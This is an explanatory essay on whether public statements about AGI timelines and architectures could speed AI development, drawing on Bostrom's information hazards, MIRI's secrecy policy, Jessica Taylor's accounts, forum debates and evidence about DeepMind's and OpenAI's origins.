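# Whether to state views on AI timelines and architectures in public

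## What is being asked, and how the question arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or what architecture it will use. Many people in and around AI research have opinions on these questions, but some hesitate to publish them. They fear that a convincing argument that a particular architecture will soon lead to AGI would help someone build it, so that AGI arrives earlier and with less time to make it safe. Others think this fear is exaggerated and the silence is harmful, because colleagues, policymakers and the public also have to plan for AGI and cannot evaluate unpublished arguments.

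Most of the texts that started the written dispute date from 2017 to 2021 and come from a small circle around one research institute in Berkeley, California.

### Timelines, architectures and two kinds of research

A person's *AI timelines* are the probabilities they assign to AGI, or some other stated level of AI, arriving by various dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit at the centre of the dispute, published a rough set in April 2017. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported no consensus among MIRI's researchers. Their combined estimate gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would still not exist in, for example, 2035. On average, though, staff thought arrival before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

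The same document gave a reason for the change. AI methods had met surprisingly few obstacles on the way to professional-level Go, which lowered MIRI's estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs machines still needed to match people in other domains. A person can publish either the date or the reason without the other.

*Architecture* here means the design of an AI system in a broad sense, covering its structure, training method and how it uses computation. "Today's neural networks will reach AGI if someone trains much bigger ones" and "they never will, because they lack a component for reasoning" are both claims about architecture. Timelines often rest on such claims, so a question about when AGI will arrive easily leads to questions about architecture.

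*Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more. *Alignment research* is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The two can be hard to separate, and MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explained why with two analogies. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. MIRI wrote that if a successful theory of alignment turned out like that, the institute should spread it as widely as possible.

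An alignment theory might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning but does not by itself enable a machine to recognise a cat in a photograph. Such a theory might open new directions in capabilities research, and MIRI thought it much less clear that spreading it would do good. MIRI also doubted that anyone could tell beforehand which kind a given insight would turn out to be.

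### A researcher with a draft

Suppose a researcher gives even odds to AGI within ten years because she believes that a known kind of network, trained with a method nobody has yet tried at scale, would learn to do most of what people do. She has not built such a system and may be wrong, but she has half written a blog post about it.

She could make an *explicit statement*, publishing the odds and describing the design so that readers can check her reasoning. She could make a *vague statement*, publishing the odds and adding only that some recent results impressed her, which hints at a reason without revealing it. Or she could delete the draft.

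The usual term for her worry, *information hazard*, comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, the definition excludes a mistaken theory of how to build AGI, even though such a theory might waste a developer's money. So the researcher should be more worried about publishing if she is more confident that the design would work.

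Bostrom's catalogue of hazards is long, and much of it (film spoilers, blackmail, computer viruses) has no bearing on her draft. Several entries do:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Her post contains no code and no blueprint, so this one hardly applies.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without detailed specifications. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, which may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. A sketch of a promising AGI design is a candidate.
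- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something that is already public. If her training method has sat unread in an old paper for years, she reveals nothing new by citing it, but she may cause people to read the paper.
- A *signalling hazard* comes from what a statement conveys about the person who makes it. Bostrom observed that some topics attract crackpots, and that serious academics avoid those topics for fear of looking like flakes.

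According to the entry on signalling, a researcher's silence is hard to interpret because outsiders can't tell whether she is keeping quiet to protect the world or her reputation.

The concept of an attention hazard needs some adjustment to apply here. Bostrom explained it with an adversary who wants to do damage and must search a vast range of options for the best way to do it. Anyone who points to a few potent options shortens that search. AI companies are not generally looking for ways to do damage, but they must choose among many research directions, and a persuasive post could shorten their search too. The resulting harm would be what Bostrom called a *development hazard*, in which progress in a field leads to new capabilities with bad consequences, whether or not any particular enemy is ready to exploit them. He counted the creation of AGI among the gravest cases, though he meant a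 system whose general reasoning exceeds that of humans, which is a somewhat higher bar than the definition above.

None of this means the researcher should delete her draft. Bostrom listed possible harms without assessing how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. Hiding an idea can also be hazardous, because someone who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. He also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. His warning that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy applies to much of what later happened at MIRI.

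### How the dispute became public

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls that talk of short timelines spread quickly through AI safety circles in early 2017, after the success of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. At a conference in Asilomar, California, an attendee joked about a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years off. Taylor writes that MIRI's leaders also shifted toward shorter timelines and that the institute became very secretive. She and other researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on.

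In November 2018, MIRI publicly announced a new policy that its research would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) brought the news to readers outside the field. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because others could learn from the outcome. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

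Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, was explaining why the institute kept its theoretical alignment work private, and his reasons had little to do with timelines. Several concerned researchers' time and concentration, since half-formed ideas are slow to explain and of little use to outsiders. Another was that the insights might turn out to help capabilities research. But Soares added that if current methods were already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's results would be less likely to influence capabilities at all. For the researcher with the draft, this implies that a belief in short timelines weakens the case for keeping theoretical research private, though it has less bearing on the case for hiding a design that its author expects to work.

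Secrecy about timelines themselves came into the open in 2019, when Taylor published a blog post called *The AI Timelines Scam*. The post's main argument was that incentives push people towards claiming that AGI is near. It also described an AI organisation, which Taylor did not name, that made a claim in three parts:

1. AGI will probably arrive within the next 20 years.
2. Many of the reasons for believing this are secret.
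3. They are secret because people who learned them could build AGI even sooner.

When an outsider who doubts the date asks for the reasons, the organisation can answer that giving them would cause the harm in question. It would say this if its reasons were excellent and could say the same if they were poor, so the refusal is very weak evidence either way. The outsider then has to judge the organisation's honesty and competence instead of its argument.

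One reader guessed that Taylor meant MIRI, which was natural given where she had worked, but the public record does not fit the guess perfectly. In 2017 MIRI's combined estimate leaned against AGI by 2035, or at least gave substantial weight to its not arriving by then, and in 2018 Soares wrote that people there disagreed significantly about timelines. Opinion at MIRI may have shifted, or the three-part version may simplify a more hedged position. The passage is second-hand evidence of what any particular organisation believed, but it is useful because it states the position clearly enough to argue with.

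In her 2021 memoir, Taylor writes that while she was at MIRI she wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop AI. She says people discouraged her because they thought a real conversation about the subject among "rationalists" would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous. (Rationalists here are members of a community devoted to better reasoning, which meets mainly on the web forum LessWrong and has long been interested in AI risk.) She adds that some people told her she was endangering the world merely by talking openly about AI in the abstract, without mentioning any specific new algorithm.

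Taylor says the unwritten post would have resembled the forecasting work she later published, and she invites readers to judge for themselves how dangerous that work is. The post would not have been an engineering document. Unexpectedly, she was the one who doubted that AGI was coming soon, and her colleagues were trying to convince her that it was. The objection was therefore to the conversation as a whole, because a sceptical estimate could provoke a reply that might contain the hazardous part.

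Her account should be treated with some care because it is one person's recollection from about four years later, in a memoir largely about her mental health during and after her time at the institute. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that she had left out important causes of her breakdown, and many readers agreed with him. His objection neither confirms nor undermines what she says about the blog post.

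Taylor's *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), her reply to the criticism, describes an exchange at MIRI that implied, as she understood it, that the institute already knew of a working AGI design and that she could find one herself on short notice just by thinking. She calls the suggestion ridiculous. Her more general complaint, which does not depend on it, is that the security rules hid the information a person would need to judge whether the rules were necessary. Staff at the institute could thus face the same difficulty as the outsider in her 2019 post.

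In a comment on the memoir, a reader quoted the sentence about the discouraged blog post and asked whether anyone believed it or wanted to defend it. The reader thought public discussion of timelines among rationalists and alignment researchers was highly unlikely to have more than a negligible effect on when AGI arrives. The possible benefit seemed much larger to the reader, because people working on alignment would reason better about something central to their problem. Several people defended the worry, with varying confidence.

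### Three questions in one

The exchange was short, and it ran together matters that need separate answers.

The question is whether public statements about timelines and architectures speed up AI development. For that to happen, somebody has to read a statement, learn something from it or take it more seriously than before, and then do something that would otherwise have happened later. The people who discouraged Taylor assumed that conversations among rationalists have this effect. The reader who challenged them assumed that they almost never do. Both could be wrong in general and right about particular statements, since "even odds within ten years" gives a developer much less to work with than a description of the training method behind the estimate.

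If stating views in public speeds up AGI development, do the benefits outweigh the speed-up? Two people can agree that a post would bring AGI forward slightly and still disagree about whether to publish it. One might publish because better planning by thousands of readers could be worth more than the time lost. The other might stay silent because she expects those days or weeks to matter a great deal for safety. They disagree about values and stakes, so further evidence about who reads blog posts will not settle the question.

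Many people treat vagueness as the safe middle course. The organisation in Taylor's 2019 post had in effect adopted it by giving a date publicly and keeping many of the reasons private. Whether that is a sound compromise depends on what the missing reasons would have taught a developer, and on how much anyone else can do with a date whose basis they cannot check.

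## Sorting a statement by what it gives away

The reasons behind a date could be anything from a graph of spending to working code, and a developer would learn very different amounts from each. Suppose the researcher with the half-written post is choosing between six versions of it, and let X stand for the architecture she has in mind. From least to most revealing, she could publish:

1. *A bare date or probability.* "I give even odds to AGI within ten years."
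2. *A date argued from public trends.* "Developers use several times more computation every year. If that continues, they will pass my estimate of what AGI needs within ten years."
3. *A measurement of current systems.* "I gave the best systems 200 research tasks. They finished 90, up from 20 last year, and they failed nearly every task that takes a person more than a day."
4. *Support for a known approach.* "Everyone has heard of X and most people expect it to stall. I think it will go all the way, and here is my argument."
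5. *The name of an obscure approach.* "The missing piece is X, from an old paper that almost nobody read."
6. *A working recipe.* "Here are the code for X, the training data, the settings and my results."

She has no recipe to publish yet, and her untried training method belongs with the obscure approaches.

### Dates, trends and measurements

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gave a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, another 40% to 45% over the following 45 years or so, and a median around 2075. By AGI he meant a system that can transform the world by the route humanity took, which is a higher bar than doing people's intellectual work. He disliked giving the numbers, partly because a probability hides the useful models behind it. For the same reason, the numbers alone would be of little use to a competitor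 looking for a design.

An argument from public trends adds an inference to facts that developers already have. Benson-Tilsen quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that the computation spent on machine learning has been growing four times as fast as it did for most of AI's history. The field is therefore moving quickly through the range of amounts that AGI might require, so the chance of AGI per year is unusually high while this growth lasts. A company that pays for the computation learns nothing about design from this argument.

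Trends alone rarely justify a short timeline, though. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 written debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Demski started at about 50% for rapidly self-improving general intelligence by around 2029. He cited an estimate that the computation in the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, or roughly 160-fold in four years. He thought this growth could not continue past 2030 without something extreme happening, which is one reason his probability was concentrated before that date. But he also said that if larger training runs were the only change, he would give no more than 10% to superintelligence (AI that does almost everything better than people) by 2030. Most of his confidence therefore depended on changes in method that he expected developers to make, so he could not fully justify his number without discussing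 architecture.

Even a measurement that looks neutral can give developers a target. Demski expected people to keep building benchmarks that expose the weaknesses of large language models, and developers to keep training their models to do well on those benchmarks. If he is right, a developer could learn what to work on next from the researcher's remark about tasks longer than a day, even though she never mentions X.

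Benson-Tilsen thought benchmarks miss the important abilities, because a practical benchmark needs short, similar tasks with clear right answers. On his view, benchmarks are a poor guide both to when AGI will arrive and to how to build it. A benchmark that gave strong evidence of approaching AGI would probably also give developers something to aim at.

### The test from the 2021 thread

One participant in the comment thread under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* proposed a way to tell the safe statements from the risky ones. "Timelines are short" is close to harmless on a forum like LessWrong. "Timelines are short because the path to AGI is X" may not be, and the commenter singled out two cases:

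- X is an obscure line of research.
- X is well known but not widely accepted, *and* the post contains new concrete evidence or good new arguments for it.

If neither holds, the commenter saw no real problem.

When X is obscure, naming it may be enough to give it away, since a reader who had never heard of X can now look it up. When X is known and contested, developers have already looked at it and decided against it or put it off, so a post endorsing X gives nothing away unless it contains something that would change their minds. When X is widely accepted, developers are already working on it.

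Of the six versions, the date and the trend pass the test. Support for a known approach also passes if the author only repeats familiar arguments. The test flags the researcher's draft and would normally flag a recipe too, because a recipe for a contested approach is very strong new evidence that the approach works. Measurements are harder to classify. A result that shows a contested method improving much faster than people expected is new concrete evidence for that method, whether or not the author draws that conclusion.

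In the second case, awkwardly, only a bad argument for a contested approach passes the test. The researcher could make her post safer by arguing less well, but it would then also be less useful to colleagues.

The test also depends on who has accepted X and when. People in the thread disagreed about this for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that known methods yield much more general intelligence when given more computation and data. The person who proposed the test thought worries about discussing the hypothesis made sense in 2017 but no longer did in 2021. By then OpenAI had released the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were far more vivid evidence for scale than a forum post could be. A company leader who had seen both and still wasn't betting on scale would be unlikely to change strategy because of another LessWrong post.

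Another participant, who thought earlier discussion of short timelines had sped up progress somewhat, replied that the great majority of AI companies still weren't taking the scaling hypothesis seriously, so many more could still commit to it. This participant also saw the hypothesis as one of a larger class of important ideas about how to build AGI, and thought the forum was close enough to the leading labs for any such idea to matter.

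They more or less agreed that the hypothesis was known and not widely accepted, but disagreed about whether repetition persuades anyone. The test assumes that it mostly doesn't. That seems reasonable for engineers who follow the literature, but less so for executives and investors, who may accept an idea because they keep hearing it from people they respect. An author who expects executives or investors to read the work should be more cautious than the test requires.

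### Who is speaking, and how much they know

The test has an exception. A famous AI researcher or a politician who published a high-profile article saying that a focused project could build AGI today would have to consider whether they were contributing to a worldwide race. The same claim in a LessWrong post would not contribute to such a race.

The article in this example gives little more than a date and need not name an architecture, so a developer would learn nothing technical from it. But a minister who reads it might conclude that money and organisation are the only remaining obstacles and that a rival government has read the same article. The six versions are ordered by how much they reveal to someone trying to design a system. A prominent speaker can also affect someone deciding whether to fund one, who may give more weight to the speaker's reputation than to the argument. An unknown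 researcher can therefore treat stating a bare date as almost harmless, but a head of government or a Nobel laureate in the field can't.

Another commenter raised a more basic objection, that the risky kind of statement requires very precise knowledge of the path to AGI. It seems implausible that anyone has such knowledge unless timelines are very short, in which case other people will soon find the same path. So the author's X is probably wrong, and if it is right, keeping quiet about it would delay AGI only a little.

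Benson-Tilsen's 2023 post gives this objection some support, although he was answering a different argument. He often met people who believed that "we just need X" to reach AGI, where X might be memory, self-play, continual learning, sparsity or AI systems that do AI research. He answered that having some version of X is a long way from having the powerful, general version people imagine. In self-play, for example, a program improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master board games. Evolution and children also use something like self-play, but theirs is much richer and contains many more structural ideas. A post that said "the answer is self-play" would leave nearly all of the work undone, so naming an approach may be very far from supplying a recipe.

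The objection is weaker where the author only has to redirect readers' effort. One participant in the 2021 thread recalled thinking, in about 2014, that a song represented by its frequencies is basically an image, so standard image techniques such as style transfer (redrawing one picture in the style of another) might do interesting things to music. The first similar paper that the participant knew of appeared in 2018. Stating the idea takes one sentence and no precise knowledge of how to build a music system, but a reader with the right skills might have tried it in an afternoon.

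The participant did not claim to know what would have happened. Perhaps few people were looking, since the companies with large music libraries wanted to stay on good terms with musicians. The idea may also have been bad, or people might not have acted on a forum post. The participant had not looked closely at whether the 2018 paper used the same method. The story is very weak evidence of a four-year loss, but it does show that a useful hint can be imprecise and take little effort to give.

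AGI is presumably harder than restyling a song, so a single hint would get a developer less of the way there. But a statement in favor of a contested approach can still help a developer if the author is right that the approach deserves more money than it is getting, even if the author doesn't know in detail how to make it work.

Obscurity may also do less to keep a paper's ideas from developers than it used to. Demski argued in the 2025 debate that AI research has suffered for more than 50 years from a failure to combine the insights of separate papers into one system. He expected an explosion of capabilities if developers' AI could merely search all existing research and turn it into the best code people know how to write, with no creativity of its own. If developers had such a system, an unread paper would stay unread only until somebody used the system to search the archive, and a researcher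 who cited the paper would be saving them a search that was about to become easy. The search would not find an idea that exists only in her head.

### Arguing that AGI is far away

People who expect AGI late may have something to hide, just like people who expect it soon. To explain why AGI is far off, they have to say what current systems lack, and if they explain this clearly, they also tell others what to work on. Someone who says "timelines are long because nobody has X" reveals X as plainly as someone who says "timelines are short because of X."

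In a 2023 post, for example, Benson-Tilsen wrote that he saw a fair number of specific "blockers" to AGI. He did not list them at that point, but he went on to describe the shortcomings of LLMs in some detail. He argued that an LLM has fixed and partial concepts, which it can combine in new ways within some range but which don't grow or change to fit new contexts. In his view, it gains concepts only from large amounts of data, and even continual training by present methods would not let it pick up new analogies quickly or create new concepts as people do. He suggested that this is because developers optimise these systems for tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples, while some of the most important signs of understanding have none of those features.

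An unfriendly reader could treat that as a list of projects. Demski, a friendly reader, did something close to this in the 2025 debate. Benson-Tilsen had said that LLMs need far more data than people do to learn the same thing (poor sample efficiency), and gave this as a reason to doubt that present methods had the ingredients of a strong mind. Demski answered with the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a human learns from. Entrants had reached the level of GPT-2 by adjusting the architecture and training on the same data more times, and Demski suggested that large companies could do something similar when they ran short of data. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 is much weaker than current systems. Demski replied that he used to think even that result was impossible, and that the budgets had been small.

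He said that when he gets interested in what LLMs can't do, "I think of ways to do those things which build from LLMs."

How much harm it does to name a gap depends on how hard the gap is to fill, and Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree about that. Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably needs several more deep ideas, of a kind that most people never have once in their lives. If so, telling developers that LLMs can't form new concepts would do little harm, just as telling physicists in 1890 that they didn't understand the atom would have done little to help them understand it. Demski compares capabilities research to a game of whack-a-mole with unlimited retries. A capabilities researcher who fails can try again, whereas a safety researcher dealing with superintelligent AI may lose everything at the first missed problem. If progress works like that, every clearly described shortcoming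 helps capabilities researchers by showing them what to fix next.

A person who argues for long timelines because the gaps are hard to fill should expect to do little harm by naming them. The harm would come mainly if that person were wrong and the gaps were easy to fill. Sceptics therefore have a reason to worry about their posts even if their best guess is that the posts will do little harm. Benson-Tilsen was very confident that current work would not soon reach AGI, but he still allowed a few percent chance that he was mistaken.

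Scepticism can also prompt the other side to reveal its reasons, which is how Taylor's unwritten post might have done the harm her colleagues feared. In the 2025 debate, Benson-Tilsen repeatedly asked Demski what he had seen that he thought justified more than even odds in five years. Demski cited past changes in training methods, published papers and growth in computation, all of which were public. If he had been relying on an obscure X, he would have had to reveal it, refuse to answer, or argue for less than he believed.

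By the end of the exchange, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030 at about 30%, down from 50%. It is hard to say how much of that drop came from the arguments, because he had said at the start that his timelines depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. They ran to decades after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and to single-digit years after conversations with some others. The drop is therefore weaker evidence for the value of giving reasons in public than it may seem.

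Benson-Tilsen also declined to give a full answer when asked why he believed LLMs would fail to form new concepts even with continual training, though apparently not to protect anyone. He said he was not being "coy", because he did not know the answer clearly either, and his descriptions were speculative hints about something neither he nor his questioner had properly grasped. Vague statements sometimes conceal a precise idea, but when the author has none, the vagueness protects nothing and a reader would be wrong to suspect a secret design.

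He found a less revealing way to argue for long timelines. He predicted that in the next few years LLMs working alone would probably not produce many new concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of their human colleagues, and would probably not do insightful science. He also doubted that a model trained on 300 times less data would match the LLMs of the day, though he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times. Others can check these forecasts against events. The forecasts give developers some goals, most of which they already had, but no method for reaching them.

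### Stopping before the remedy

Steven Byrnes, who also argues that LLMs have limits human learners don't, restricted the scope of his own argument in 2026. His *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* concerns continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability, since a model retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

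Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a network learning the video game Breakout by trial and error over a million steps, changing its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) along the way. A second network, a transformer like those used for LLMs, is trained to imitate the first throughout this process, and then its weights are fixed. To keep imitating a player that keeps improving, the second network would have to reproduce in its temporary activity what the first achieved through lasting changes to its weights over a huge number of steps. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice, and that the only realistic way to get the results of the learning process is to run it. He concludes that a model can't acquire open-ended learning by imitating people who have it.

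Byrnes declined to say in the post whether developers could add such learning to LLMs in some other way, for instance by modifying the training that follows the imitation stage, though he mentioned that he believed it was impossible. When a commenter sketched a possible set-up, he replied that such a system might or might not exist and that the matter was outside the post's scope. He said he wanted to make one narrow teaching point, so his refusal to comment is poor evidence that he was guarding a dangerous idea. But his argument about imitation doesn't need a proposal for adding such learning, so someone who *was* worried about information hazards could make the same argument and leave the proposal out.

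The post did contain a few pointers. Byrnes used game-playing systems that learn by trial and error as his model of real continual learning, and he placed the human brain in the same broad family. He also expected someone to eventually invent real continual learning, as an explicit learning algorithm that changes its own weights. On the six-part list, this is mild support for a known approach, so general that a developer would still have to do all the inventing.

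His readers were less restrained. The commenter with the set-up said there was a limit to how far they wanted to go in "brainstorming capabilities improvements", and then outlined what they called an obvious approach, in which the model learns something within its working text and further training moves that knowledge into the weights. Someone else asked what would happen if the first layer of the network could use the last layer's output from the previous step. A third pointed to a method that the company Sakana published in February 2026, in which a second network almost instantly generates small updates to an LLM's weights. Byrnes did not think Sakana's method was the continual learning he had in mind.

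By the 2021 test, Byrnes gave away very little by naming the gap. His post was partly a response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had recently suggested in public that longer working texts might be enough for continual learning. Sakana was also already publishing its own attempts. The suggestions in the comments are harder to judge. The first was obvious, according to its author, and the third was already in print. But the second was a change of architecture proposed on the spot, and nobody in the discussion could have known whether it would work without trying it.

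## Tracing how a public statement could bring AGI sooner

If the researcher publishes her post about X and a company builds AGI using X five years later, the post may have had nothing to do with it. Even if someone acted sooner because of the post, AGI may not have arrived any earlier. At least five kinds of reader could make AGI arrive sooner, and each would leave different evidence.

| Channel | Who has to read the statement | What they have to change | What trace this would leave |
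|---|---|---|---|
| A developer takes up the idea | An engineer or research lead who can run the experiment | Try X now instead of later or never | A citation, a dated internal message, an experiment log |
| Researchers move to the approach | People choosing a project or a job | Drop other work for X | Job changes, a run of papers on X |
| Investors fund it | Someone with money to place | Pay for work that would have gone unfunded | Investment memos, the dates and sizes of funding rounds |
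| Someone founds a company | A possible founder | Start sooner, or start at all | Founders' emails, early pitches, court testimony |
| A government decides it is in a race | Ministers, officials and their advisers | Spend money or loosen rules to get ahead | Speeches, budgets and strategy papers that cite the statement |

If an engineer forwards the post with the words "let's try this", that is good evidence that the post influenced the engineer. But if the engineer had already booked the computers for that experiment, the post didn't speed the company up, and if X turns out not to work, the post slowed the company down. Testimony that a statement influenced someone is therefore only part of the evidence needed to show that it brought AGI closer, and the best-known cases rest mostly on testimony.

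### Having an idea and betting on it

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his 2008 thesis on how to define and measure machine intelligence. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2023) reminded him that the thesis had suggested testing a machine by having it fill in words in a sample of text, which is roughly how developers later trained large language models. Legg agreed that events had matched the thesis closely. In the theory he drew on, an extremely good sequence predictor already solves much of the problem of general intelligence, and adding search and a reward signal makes it a general agent.

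So an idea close to the one that worked was in print in 2008, and its author helped to run one of the world's leading AI labs, but the lab still didn't commit to it early. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computation, data and network size that go into it. According to the review, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence.

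Legg's thesis proposed filling in missing words as a test, which is different from telling a developer to train an enormous network to do it. Still, the case suggests that a developer can know of an idea for a decade without acting on it. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to mention an idea, but less so for someone with a good argument, because DeepMind seems to have lacked confidence in scale, which a persuasive post can supply.

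In the interview with Patel, Legg shared his own views quite freely. He expected AGI around 2028. He said current models lacked anything like episodic memory, which lets a person learn a specific fact quickly and remember it the next day, and that the fix would probably be a change of architecture. He also thought real creativity would require models to search through possibilities. When Patel asked how DeepMind was training its new models, Legg said he couldn't say much, except that it was doing roughly the same kind of scaling as others, with its own tricks.

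It would be hard to trace the effect of those remarks, because a developer who started work on memory after hearing them would look much like one who started after noticing that chatbots forget people's names.

### From talk of short timelines to OpenAI

One participant in the 2021 thread said that discussion of short timelines had some effect on research into scaling laws. In this account, that research had some effect on OpenAI's decision to scale up its models aggressively, and the scaling accelerated progress "by a decent amount." The participant only "kind of" believed that public discussion brings AGI sooner, and did not think the effect was huge.

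Each step is plausible. Someone who expects AGI soon has a reason to study how much more computation improves performance, and an executive who sees performance rise along a smooth curve has a reason to pay for more computation. But if the talk was one of several reasons for the research, and the research was one of several reasons for OpenAI's strategy, only a small part of the acceleration is due to the talk.

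AlphaGo's success, which preceded the talk of short timelines in early 2017, may also have led to the research on scaling. It could have impressed the people who went on to study scaling whether or not they heard anyone discuss dates. Distinguishing this explanation from the participant's would require the scaling researchers' own account of why they began, preferably written at the time. The participant named no researchers and cited no documents, but said in a later comment that they had changed their mind over the years about how many important people in AI follow LessWrong. That supports the claim that the right people were reading, but doesn't establish what they did next.

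Some people acted on this fear. *Just pivot to AI: The secret is out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that its writer used to tell people not to work on AI at all, because any impressive project might convince more people of the scaling hypothesis. The writer gave up this position after concluding that the secret was out. The hypothesis may not have been much of a secret, though. The same page includes the view that looser versions of it were well known before 2019. If so, belief in the hypothesis spread around that time, rather than knowledge of it, much as at DeepMind.

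A much older case shows how little a bare date may move researchers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, the inventor recalls that his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that computers would pass the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge takes them for human) by 2029. He says the prediction alarmed people at Stanford, and AI experts then held an international conference to assess it. Most of them disagreed with him, by his account. In a poll there, the average estimate was 100 years, and a fifth of the experts thought it would never happen. He was recalling this more than twenty years later, and the conference may have changed some minds in ways the poll didn't show.

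### Yudkowsky, DeepMind and OpenAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has warned for many years that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced the post, in which Altman gave three reasons:

- Yudkowsky got many people, Altman included, interested in AGI.
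- He helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion.
- He was "critical in the decision to start openai."

Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he is a first-hand witness to his own interest in AGI and to the decision to start the company, but he is not a neutral one. Smoking Robot read the post as a counter-attack, about two months after Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his contemporaries for humanity's coming end. The post may also have been partly a compliment, since Henry Farrell (2025) writes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Either motive would tempt Altman to exaggerate.

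Other accounts partly support the claim about DeepMind. The newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review: The Infinity Machine* summarises Mallaby's account, in which Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for seed capital. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who believed that superhuman AI was coming, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first backer.

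The introduction was private, so Thiel did not need to have read anything Yudkowsky had published, and the founders were already raising money for their company when they met Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), relaying a New York Times report, says that Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house and won him over by talking about chess, especially the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. DeepMind's podcast page *Demis Hassabis* also credits his love of chess with helping him get start-up funding.

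Public statements played a less direct part. The summit existed because people had argued openly for years that such machines were possible, and it put founders and an investor's acquaintances in the same building. DeepMind's page lists the talk Hassabis gave there in 2010 on building AGI through systems neuroscience, so he was publicly advocating an architecture while he looked for money. In *Demis Hassabis: Why AGI Is Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution*, he told Harry Stebbings that around 2010, when almost nobody was working on AI, Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would happen. Hassabis mentioned the posts to show that his own expectations had hardly changed, and did not say that they brought in any money.

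Without Yudkowsky's introduction, DeepMind might not have waited long for an investor, since Hassabis was speaking at a gathering of the people most likely to help him. But few investors took AGI seriously at the time, so the introduction could have mattered more than a similar one would today.

Thiel's later behaviour suggests that persuading more people does not always bring in more money. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, he was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because doing so was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing further because the project had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind then ran into funding constraints, which led it to sell itself in 2014 to Google, which had vastly more money than Thiel.

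A publication can also discourage funding, at least for rivals. Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded." The email is weak evidence about blog posts, because it concerns releasing a product rather than stating an opinion, but it shows that someone who knew investors well expected an open release to reduce funding for newcomers.

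Altman's remark about OpenAI itself is the hardest to use because he does not say what Yudkowsky's influence was. A founder might have concluded from the warnings that somebody careful should build AGI first, or might have ignored them and kept only the suggestion that AGI was possible and would be enormously powerful. Either way, a statement meant to stop people from building AGI could have helped start a company. The remark should still count as real evidence for the founding channel because it comes from a founder, but Altman's post does not estimate how much sooner AGI will arrive because OpenAI exists.

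### A forecaster who expected trouble

In April 2025 Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, complained in *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) that people worried about AI spend too much time forecasting dates. In the discussion under it, a commenter called titotal argued that if you convince investors that timelines are short without also convincing them to care about the danger, they will rush to put money into AI and make timelines even shorter.

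Ben West replied on 13 April that he had worried about this before publishing a paper of his own, and that he didn't feel the fears had come true. He didn't name the paper, but said he was its corresponding author and that Elmore might have had it in mind. It is almost certainly *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which the evaluation group METR had published in March and which lists him as corresponding author.

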